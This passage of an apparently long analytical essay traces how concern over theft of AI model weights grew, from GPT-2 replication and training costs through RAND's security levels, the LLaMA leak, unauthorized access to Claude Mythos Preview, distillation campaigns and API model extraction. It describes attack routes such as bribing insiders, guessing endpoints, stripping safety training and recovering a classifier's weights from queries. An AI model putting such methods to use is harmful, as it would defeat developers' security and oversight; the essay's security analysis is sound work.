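The students first had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted, but it had not published the collection. The students took links with more than three votes from an existing archive of Reddit posts. They extracted the text of the pages, kept only the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They also left out Wikipedia, because several of the standard tests use its text.

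The students adapted their code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate fake news articles and study how to detect them. Grover was similar to GPT-2 and had a training set of similar size, so the students could reuse many of its settings. To split text into tokens, they used the program that OpenAI had published with its small models.

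The copy's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Shevlane describes its results as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than the next largest version's. The students published the weights, so anyone could download a model about as good as the one OpenAI was withholding. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the project as a security case, on the grounds that a malicious group with enough skill and compute could have done the same.

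The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that they had shown it wasn't. They also argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

The $50,000 figure covers one training run. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the project had used about $500,000 worth of free compute to train ten versions, though the first was the best. An early version of their post gave the larger figure, and a commenter asked who had a spare $500,000. The students removed that figure because they thought it was misleading. Gokaslan believed that a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000 by letting a single run take more than a month.

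All of these figures are below the $1 million cost of the hypothetical attack. A thief who had copied GPT-2 on the day OpenAI announced it would have saved between $10,000 and $500,000 and had the model about six months before everyone else. For a text generator of that quality, those benefits would not have justified a costly intrusion.

Getting a similar model could be much easier than breaking into a company. In May 2019, the Grover team withheld its largest model from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email. The lead developer, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he looked up the sender's name online and that a university address might help. Anyone able to pose as a researcher could probably have got the weights for free. Zellers was not very worried because he thought his team's detection software was a sufficient defense.

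### Why the debate turned to publication norms

Many researchers concluded that secrecy could delay the spread of a model only by months. Some had predicted this from the start; Shevlane cites a New York University professor who told the press that one person with enough compute could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text, including that of a Reddit conspiracy theory forum.

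OpenAI never expected to keep GPT-2 secret for long. It wanted to limit the number of groups that could publish such a model at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. Shevlane considers the staged release partly successful in these aims, because four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a comparable model.

Preventing theft would have achieved little, because honest researchers were going to publish an equivalent model within months. Persuading those researchers to wait would have achieved more, but this was hard because there were so many of them. Shevlane notes that a leading machine-learning conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations, and that more than half of the papers came entirely from academic institutions, which have little power to stop their staff from publishing.

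Companies have more control over their employees, and several of them cooperated. Hugging Face, which built conversational AI at the time, trained its own version of GPT-2 but held back the larger sizes until OpenAI released its own. The Israeli company AI21 did the same out of respect for OpenAI's staff, although it thought they were exaggerating the risk of fake news. The chipmaker NVIDIA did not release the weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model. Cameron says it feared bad publicity. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include the large AI companies, held a dinner to discuss whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. The guests did not agree, but one industry leader left interested in adding such a check.

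There was plenty of work to do on publication norms, and some of it had visible results, though theft hardly came up. OpenAI's posts of February, August and November 2019 discuss whether others might replicate GPT-2 but not whether someone might steal it.

These priorities made sense for GPT-2 itself. They are harder to defend as preparation for more powerful models, which was part of OpenAI's purpose and Shlegeris's whole argument to Leahy. Norms influence people who care what their colleagues think or can be persuaded by argument, as Leahy was, but they have no effect on a spy. If withholding a model was going to matter much more in five years, so was securing the computers that held it, and OpenAI could have used GPT-2 to practice that too.

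Publication norms did not really remove the need for security. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. GPT-2 stayed ahead of its public copies for about six months because others had to rebuild it. A leak requires no rebuilding, so the delay can be far shorter.

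### What the replicators started with

The replications of GPT-2 were cheap partly because other people had already done much of the work. OpenAI had published a small working version, some of the code and a paper describing the model. The Grover team had published training code for a very similar system. The data was on the public internet.

Google supplied the compute, partly to promote its chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for them because, for a while, they were the easiest hardware for training such a large model. Researchers who used the chips for free would publish papers, and companies that wanted to build on that work would then have to rent the chips. After the publicity about Leahy, Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because it did not want headlines about giving away compute for dangerous purposes. NVIDIA had a similar motive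 for publishing the code for its large model, since the code helped people train on NVIDIA's chips.

Neither the developers of later models nor their imitators can count on such favorable conditions. A chip company might give away $500,000 worth of computing time as advertising, but it is very unlikely to do the same for a model that costs $100 million to train. Imitators have to guess far more than Leahy did if the developer publishes no paper, and they may not even know the model exists if the developer keeps it secret.

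Failed attempts also become more expensive. The Brown students could train ten versions because each run cost them nothing. At $100 million a run, ten attempts would cost $1 billion. An experienced company would need fewer because it could test its ideas on small models first, but it would still have to budget for some failures, an expense that a thief avoids by taking the version that worked.

A copy that matches the original on one measure may still fall short on another. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) describes a developer's models that predicted test text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but did worse after fine-tuning to follow instructions. The developer's leading theory was that OpenAI had trained on much more data than later research would recommend for a model of that size. Seven years after GPT-2's release, the developer still had to investigate why the smallest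 version was good, even though its weights were freely available.

The rebuilding of GPT-2 in 2019 shows that researchers can quickly reproduce a well-documented model costing tens of thousands of dollars when a sponsor provides the chips. It is poor evidence that they could do the same with an expensive model that its developer does not describe, so it supports a narrower conclusion than many people drew from it.

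### GPT-2 for less than $100

GPT-2 now costs very little to rebuild. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy estimated that the original training run had taken 168 hours and cost about $43,000. With nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models, he could train a model in about three hours for $73 that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of language and reasoning.

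That is about 600 times cheaper after seven years, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the fall to better chips, software, algorithms and data, and expects further improvements. The software company Apidog reports a more recent record of 1.65 hours. At the $24 an hour that Karpathy pays for eight chips, that run would cost about $40, though Apidog puts the cost at $48.

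If the $100 million model from the earlier example also became 2.5 times cheaper to rebuild every year, the cost would fall to $40 million after one year and $16 million after two, and would take about five years to reach the $1 million cost of the intrusion. Cheap rebuilding therefore protects an expensive model from theft only once the model is badly out of date. Frontier models also may not follow the same trend as GPT-2.

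The price of using AI has fallen faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. These figures cover what users pay to run a model, so they are weak evidence of what a competitor would pay to train one. But falling prices do reduce the incentive for theft, since few people will risk stealing a model if they can soon rent an equally good one for a fraction of a cent per question.

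Renting leaves a criminal exposed to the company's monitoring. Open weights do not, and the best of them are not far behind.

### What a stolen model is worth when others catch up in months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a closed model with at least the same score first became publicly available. For several leading open-weight models, the gap was between two and six months, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

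The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

Other tests suggest a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks may measure the models' abilities more accurately.

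This speed changes the comparison between theft and training. Someone who wants a frontier model but can't afford to train one can simply wait until a company gives away something equally good. The original cost of training then no longer matters. Let *d* be what it is worth to the thief to have the better model for one day, *L* the number of days until equally good weights are free, and *S*, as before, the thief's own delay, also in days. Theft beats waiting only if

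*A* < *d*(*L* − *S*).

Suppose the wait is 93 days and the thief needs 14 of them to set up the copy, which leaves 79 days of advantage. If each day is worth $10,000, the thief gains $790,000, so a $1 million attack isn't worthwhile, even if the developer spent $100 million on training. If each day is worth $100,000, the thief gains $7.9 million, far more than the attack costs. The attack is also worthwhile at $10,000 a day if the wait is nine months, or about 270 days, because the thief then gains about $2.6 million.

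So the old argument still applies to some thieves. A spammer who needs decent text can use a slightly older free model instead of stealing one. Epoch AI has found that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and it concludes that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with any fixed level of capability.

A lead of a few months is worth a lot to others. Many customers still pay for the best closed models although free ones are close behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, attributes this to the more valuable tasks that each new closed model makes possible. A foreign intelligence agency or a rival AI company could value the lead far more than an ordinary customer, especially if the model speeds up AI research.

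The published gaps also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before offering it to the public, and an open-weight equivalent appears three months later, a thief who copies the model on the first day of internal use gets a lead of about six months.

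A group that can't afford to train its own model can wait for a free substitute only as long as somebody keeps publishing weights. In 2019 two students could train and publish a model on donated chips. Today it takes companies like Moonshot and Amazon, which have to pay for the training and could decide to keep their next model private. If they did, such a group would have nothing to wait for, and stealing a model would become much more attractive.

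## What changed after 2020

In May 2020, nine months after two students released their copy of GPT-2, OpenAI described GPT-3, which no student could have afforded to train. It has 175 billion parameters, more than 110 times as many as GPT-2. Over the next few years, the leading companies stopped publishing their best models and sold access to them instead, and governments began to worry that foreign states would steal the weights.

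### The cost of training

Researchers usually estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and that running the finished model takes about two. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Generating one token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. Someone who stole the weights could therefore generate 900 billion tokens, or roughly 675 billion words, before using as much compute as OpenAI used for training.

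Stanford University's AI Index, the source of RAND's figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4 million. The $1 million break-in that would have lost money on GPT-2 would have saved a thief about $3 million on GPT-3 and $77 million on GPT-4. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Brundage compared such sums with the roughly $1 billion reportedly spent on Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. He expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they didn't already. Even one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history could then cost less than training the model it stole.

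GPT-3 also took much longer to copy than GPT-2, about two years compared with about six months. Leahy, whose copy of GPT-2 had turned out badly, co-founded a volunteer group called EleutherAI to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. By February 2022, the group's largest model had 20 billion parameters. BLOOM, one of the first models of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, appeared in July 2022, after hundreds of researchers had worked on it using a French public supercomputer.

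### Scaling laws and the value of the largest model

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that error fell smoothly as models, datasets and training compute grew, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. The scaling exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89).

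GPT-3 showed that small reductions in error could bring large gains in ability. After seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, the full model answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters answered only about half of them. A group that could afford to train only the smaller version would have had good reason to want the larger one.

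Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape, such as its number of layers, mattered much less than its size. This supported Hanson's view that the choice between reasonable architectures seldom matters much, and it made a trained model a better target for thieves than its design.

Ideas still mattered, though. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data they used. The team's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute. DeepMind published the result, so other developers could use it without stealing anything. The finding also made weights easier to steal and use, because a model with a quarter as many parameters takes a quarter of the time to copy and needs far fewer chips to run.

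### Selling access and keeping the weights

OpenAI opened its first commercial API in June 2020. It said it chose an API over publishing the weights because sales would help pay for its research, most outsiders would struggle to run such large models themselves, and it could respond to misuse more easily. It had released all of GPT-2 within nine months of announcing it, but it did not release GPT-3's weights.

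This gave the weights a commercial value that GPT-2's had never had. A rival with the file and enough chips could sell the same service without paying for the training. Developers also disclosed less about their methods. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Anyone trying to rebuild GPT-4 had far less to work from than the Brown students had when they rebuilt GPT-2.

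Selling access also made the weights harder to protect. Yudkowsky had wanted an AGI project to keep its system in a guarded room with no outside connection, but a company with paying customers has to keep its model online. RAND treats this as a basic constraint on how far commercial AI developers can isolate the computers that hold the weights.

Governments were also taking more interest in AI, a change that began before GPT-3. In 2017, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions made it harder for Chinese companies to train competitive models, which gave them more reason to want models that were already trained, provided they had enough chips to run them.

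### The 2022 call for extraordinary effort

Ladish and Heim published their post on information security in May 2022. Heim worked on AI governance, and Ladish worked on security at Anthropic. Ladish (2024) recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he and Ben Mann had been the company's entire security team at the time, both part-time.

Ladish and Heim expected states to target AGI developers partly because AI would be useful to militaries and intelligence agencies long before it reached human level. China had used automated propaganda against Taiwan's elections in 2018, so it could plausibly want a language model like GPT-3. Models that write code might help hackers. There was a precedent in the drone industry, where Chinese hackers attacked more than 100 American companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. AI companies had also raised $216.6 billion,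 enough to attract ordinary industrial espionage. Military planners could read the same arguments about AGI that had persuaded Ladish and Heim. They acknowledged, however, that states might leave AGI developers alone if AGI seemed too far off to matter.

They argued that ordinary security would not be enough because an AI company gives attackers many ways in. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need to use the models. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that AI developers commonly use, has over 20 million lines of code, and a flaw in any component could let an intruder in. People are often easier to exploit than software. In 2020, hackers who were probably teenagers took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates by manipulating a few employees. In 2022, the group Lapsus$, which may also have consisted partly of teenagers, broke into the chipmaker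 NVIDIA. If amateurs could do this, a company would need exceptional defenses to keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

Ladish and Heim mentioned the theft of language models, but like Zabel and Muehlhauser three years earlier, they mostly discussed intellectual property and "AGI systems" as a whole rather than weights in particular.

Several readers doubted that theft was the main problem. One commenter agreed that state cyberattacks were extremely hard to stop but did not think this was very relevant, because little of the research that advances AI capabilities spreads through espionage. Another asked which secrets were worth keeping when most papers described their methods in detail and open versions of systems like GPT-3 soon followed. An author replied that publication norms were slowly changing.

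The first commenter was probably right about 2022. Researchers could learn most new methods by reading papers or hiring each other's colleagues, so spying added little. But the objection is about research, and a published paper does not give its readers the trained model. The commenter seems to have partly recognized this, because they later edited the comment to add that misaligned AIs obviously should not leak.

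Another reader wondered whether the risk of theft helped explain why no company had yet spent $1 billion on training a model. Someone replied that film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are just as easy to copy. The comparison works for commercial losses, since a studio can profit despite piracy. It works less well for a dangerous model, because a single stolen copy could do harm that revenue would not make up for.

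Other readers questioned whether a private company could keep out a major state. One of the authors thought it might be possible with extraordinary effort, but called this "an untested hypothesis".

### The LLaMA leak and the commitments of 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing the files through BitTorrent.

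Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. At two bytes per parameter, that version takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick. Within days of the leak, a programmer released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Stanford researchers then turned that smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600, using answers from an OpenAI model as training data. Ladish and his colleagues later removed the safety training from LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for a few hundred dollars.

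RAND counts at most two known cases by early 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. One was LLaMA, whose leak RAND describes as irreversible. The other was a Mistral model that performed almost as well as GPT-4 and was posted online by an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the source seems to have been someone with permission to use the weights rather than a hacker.

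The LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how well a company can protect a model it is determined to keep private, because Meta had given the weights to many outsiders. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, so the harm from the leak was apparently not enough to put the company off open release. But the leak showed how quickly people would copy and modify a model once they had its weights, at a time when other companies were deciding to keep theirs private.

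In April 2023, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours added information security to the careers it recommends most highly. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* argued that hackers might steal the details of an extremely powerful AI model, and that control of it could pass from careful developers to reckless people. AI companies had told the organization that security jobs were important and hard to fill. The article also said that people who never found a job at an AI company would still have valuable skills, since the US government expected the number of information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Four years earlier, Zabel and Muehlhauser had made much the same case to a smaller audience.

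In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI formally promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government who possessed the weights and how they were protecting them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

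Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December. Both documents tie safety requirements, including security, to what a model can do, which let companies say when they would need stronger protection. But a promise to secure the weights means little until someone specifies which attackers the security has to stop.

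### RAND's list of attacks

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These include guessing passwords, bribing employees, planting a job candidate, finding a less secure copy of the file, seizing the building by military force, model extraction, and distillation. The researchers found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, though not necessarily against an AI company.

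The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. They judged eight of the attacks infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. Defenses that stop criminal gangs could therefore fail against these eight attacks.

The scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. A state has the resources to keep trying. If it makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

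RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker. Ladish described the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Attackers the company can keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making basic, random attacks |
| 2 | Opportunists using ransomware or mass phishing |
| 3 | Well-resourced groups without state backing, such as Lapsus$ |
| 4 | States making a moderate effort, or for which the company is a low priority |
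| 5 | The most capable states making a determined effort |

The lower levels are better supported because the experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do. They agreed much less about the abilities of states, which keep their best methods secret. They also agreed that insiders were a serious risk and that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

RAND thought companies could take most of the urgent steps it recommended within about a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer employees read them, and hiring outside experts to attempt realistic attacks. But RAND concluded that no one could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states.

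### Company security from 2024 to 2026

In a talk in February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members to a few dozen people and was due to double again. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to level 3, and a few to level 4, but that level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. If only one company spent that much, it would fall behind its competitors.

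Brundage was more hopeful about protecting weights than methods, because hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read its weights directly. Engineers can therefore limit how much data leaves the data center. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the data center can send out only 5 gigabytes a day, enough for about a million answers of 750 words each. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 400 days to copy the weights. This defense gets weaker as the service grows. If the same model gave a billion answers a day, a thief who disguised the theft as 1% of the traffic could finish in about six weeks.

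Companies can also make it harder for one employee to take the file. A log of policy changes kept by Anthropic (2026) includes the controls it was planning in October 2024. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and fake weights would act as bait for intruders. The benefit of requiring approval is easy to see in Nevo's example of fifty employees who each have a 2% chance of leaking the file. The chance that at least one would leak it is 64%. If it takes two willing employees, the chance that there are at least two falls to

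1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 26%.

If only ten employees have access, it falls to 1.6%, and the two would still have to find each other. These figures assume that employees decide independently. A spy agency could bribe or threaten several of them, so the figures understate the risk from a state.

In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened the protections for its weights when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did so because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its standard covered. An earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. The experts RAND consulted had regarded insiders as one of the main dangers.

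A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped presenting some of its future security standards as commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that RAND's level 4 became a recommendation for the whole industry, while Anthropic kept the protections it already had. Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

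Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think Anthropic was better off being honest about a promise it might not keep. They also pointed out that if the problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends roughly level 4 security for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also promises to fund ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It suggests that developers would not have to treat a state as a threat to their weights if that state were bound by a credible safety agreement, so diplomacy would partly substitute for security.

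Governments have so far required less than this. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect their unreleased weights, but not to reach a particular RAND level.

Progress since Ladish's talk looks slow. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 that both companies were at or just below level 3. The comparison is rough, because the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter and Ladish's estimate was a guess about most of the leading companies. But the companies have hired many security specialists since 2022 and apparently still can't reliably keep out skilled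 hackers working for a government.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a full, 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so for a model it had not put on sale. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

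The plan depended on keeping everyone else out, but according to The Next Web, a small group on the chat service Discord got into the model the day Anthropic announced it. The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way the company had named others. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

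The group used the model on Anthropic's computers and did not copy the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access after discovering it. The incident was therefore much less serious than a theft. But it is not reassuring, because hobbyists with a contractor's access and a good guess got past the restrictions on a model that Anthropic considered unusually dangerous, and a state would have tried harder.

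Anthropic needed to restrict the model only briefly. In June, less than three months later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company also offered Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of trusted users. A thief who copied Mythos Preview in April would have had its abilities as early as the defenders did, without the later safeguards. The restriction was useful only because it gave defenders a head start, and a theft in the first week would have taken away nearly all of that lead.

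OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had also gained time, but the main threat then was honest researchers who might publish a copy. By 2026, a company with a model like Mythos could reasonably expect to be a few months ahead of everyone else, and the company's security would help determine whether it kept that lead.

### Copying through queries

The thefts that companies and governments described in the most detail in 2026 were of model outputs. In February, Anthropic revealed that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Just Security reports a total of more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

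The US government took up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies seem to match American models at a fraction of the cost. In September, three agencies issued a joint warning, which NSA announced on its website. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the warning covers activity since late 2024 and lists which American models each company targeted. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy.

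Locking down a data center does not stop attackers from training a model on another model's answers, because they get those answers by using the service as customers do. Brundage still thinks the weights are worth guarding. Even if DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen anyone prove, R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests. An attacker who needs the full abilities of the original model may have to steal its weights.

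Restricting access also seems to limit distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models were new and few people could use them for much of that period, so the number may rise.

### Older assumptions that still hold

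Several beliefs that made theft seem unimportant before 2020 are still at least partly true. Methods continue to leak through conversations and job changes, and companies may never manage to keep many of them secret. Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months, so most stolen models would quickly lose their advantage. AI takeoff could also still be fast.

Governments have not taken over AI development as expected, but they now work more closely with the companies. According to Axios, Anthropic is deploying Claude Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Brundage doubts that companies could require security clearances for everyone, since many of their most important researchers are not US citizens.

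Brundage also thinks competition still discourages companies from spending enough on security. When he wrote in early 2025, no developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, and a security measure that slowed research by half would have been commercially impossible. A company might also be hacked without the public finding out, and its users and the country could suffer while the company faced no consequences.

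Yudkowsky's view that an AI project must guard against major governments has held up best, and RAND's much more detailed study later showed how difficult that is. By the end of 2026, the two companies in the security reviews were still at least one level below what it would take to stop even a moderate effort by a state.

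## Evidence that separates the explanations

By 2023, companies and governments agreed that someone might steal model weights. But so much had changed by then that most of the five explanations for the earlier neglect fit at least part of what happened. Choosing between them is easier in cases where they predict different outcomes.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations differ on whether people were worried about theft at all. If people were worried but seldom published, budgets, job advertisements and private documents from before 2020 should show it. If people had reason to ignore theft, those sources should show little private effort to prevent it.

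The explanations also differ on whether anyone had thought the matter through. Someone who expected a government takeover, a takeoff lasting weeks, or models that anyone could cheaply rebuild had a reason to think guarding weights was worth little, and could have given it if asked. Someone used to thinking of secrets as ideas and code may never have considered the question. A text that discusses the theft of a trained model and dismisses it would be evidence of a judgement, since an oversight would leave no such text.

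Finally, the explanations differ on what had to change before people became concerned. If people neglected protecting weights because models were cheap to train, the price of training had to rise. Otherwise, people had to change their minds about who would build advanced AI, what would make it work, or how fast it would improve.

### Predictions and dates

| Explanation | When concern should rise | What happened |
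|---|---|---|
| People worried but seldom published | In private before 2020, in print later | Open Philanthropy sought one expert from February 2018; Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 |
| A government project would build decisive AI | When companies clearly lead and no government takes over | Companies led by 2018; published concern grew from 2022 |
| Ideas and code mattered most | When known methods prove to work at scale, in 2020 | Little on weights until 2022 |
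| AI would improve too fast | When people come to expect a slower takeoff, from 2018 | No visible rise in 2018 |
| Models were cheap to rebuild | When training costs more than theft, from 2020 and much more by 2023 | Concern grew from 2022 and spread widely in 2023 |

GPT-3 is less informative than it looks, because it made training more expensive and supported the scaling hypothesis at the same time. If *A* and *B* are two explanations and *E* is a piece of evidence, then

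odds of *A* against *B* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*).

Suppose rising costs and changing beliefs would each have made more concern about protecting weights 80% likely after GPT-3. Then the rise in concern does not favor either explanation.

OpenAI's behavior in 2019 is more useful evidence, because some of its staff already expected far more dangerous models within about five years, while GPT-2 itself was still cheap. If beliefs about future models drove concern about theft, OpenAI should have been discussing it. Its three main posts about GPT-2 that year discussed replication instead. Suppose the posts had a 40% chance of omitting theft if beliefs drove concern and an 80% chance if costs did. The odds would then double in favor of costs. These percentages are invented, and doubling the odds may overstate the evidence, since OpenAI could have discussed theft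 internally.

The delay after GPT-3 also favors the explanation based on training costs. There was plenty of evidence by May 2020 that existing methods worked at scale, yet Ladish and Heim called for better security only two years later, and a 2021 study of AI espionage discussed the scaling hypothesis without mentioning stolen weights. Training costs rose more gradually, and a thief would have saved far more by stealing GPT-4, released in 2023, than by stealing GPT-3.

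But in those years LLaMA also leaked, governments took more interest in AI, and AI companies hired people to protect models. Ladish was working on security at Anthropic when he and Heim published their post, so part of the delay may just be the time it took for companies to create such jobs.

The explanation that people paid little attention to protecting weights because they expected a fast takeoff fits the dates worst. Christiano published his case for a slow takeoff in 2018, and the readers he persuaded should then have worried more about theft, but there is no sign that they did. Kokotajlo's writing moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 he accepted a fairly slow takeoff and treated spying mainly as a gradual leak of innovations. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote six years later, describes a much faster takeoff and includes the theft of a model's weights.

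The expectation of a government project is hard to test this way because it had no deadline. Companies were building the leading language models by 2018, but someone who expected the military to step in eventually could have kept expecting it for years.

### Trained models as targets in 2016

Computer security researchers are a useful comparison group because they worked in the same years as the writers on AI risk and knew the same public facts about AI, but some of them treated trained models as worth stealing. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed how to reconstruct a simple classifier, such as a spam filter, from its decisions. A spammer who knows how a filter works can write messages that get past it.

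*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to commercial services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, let customers upload data, trained a model on it, and answered queries to the model. Google and BigML also let the model's owner charge other people for predictions. The researchers asked whether a paying user could copy the model and stop paying.

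For the simplest models, copying takes only school algebra. A logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes, such as people with high and low incomes. If **x** is a list of *d* numbers describing a person, the model gives the probability of a high income as

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(**w**·**x** + *b*))),

where **w** is a list of *d* weights and *b* is one more number learned in training. Rearranging gives

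ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + *b*.

The attacker chooses **x** and the service returns *p*, so each query gives a linear equation in which only **w** and *b* are unknown. There are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. A model with 40 inputs takes 41 queries, however much data its owner used to train it.

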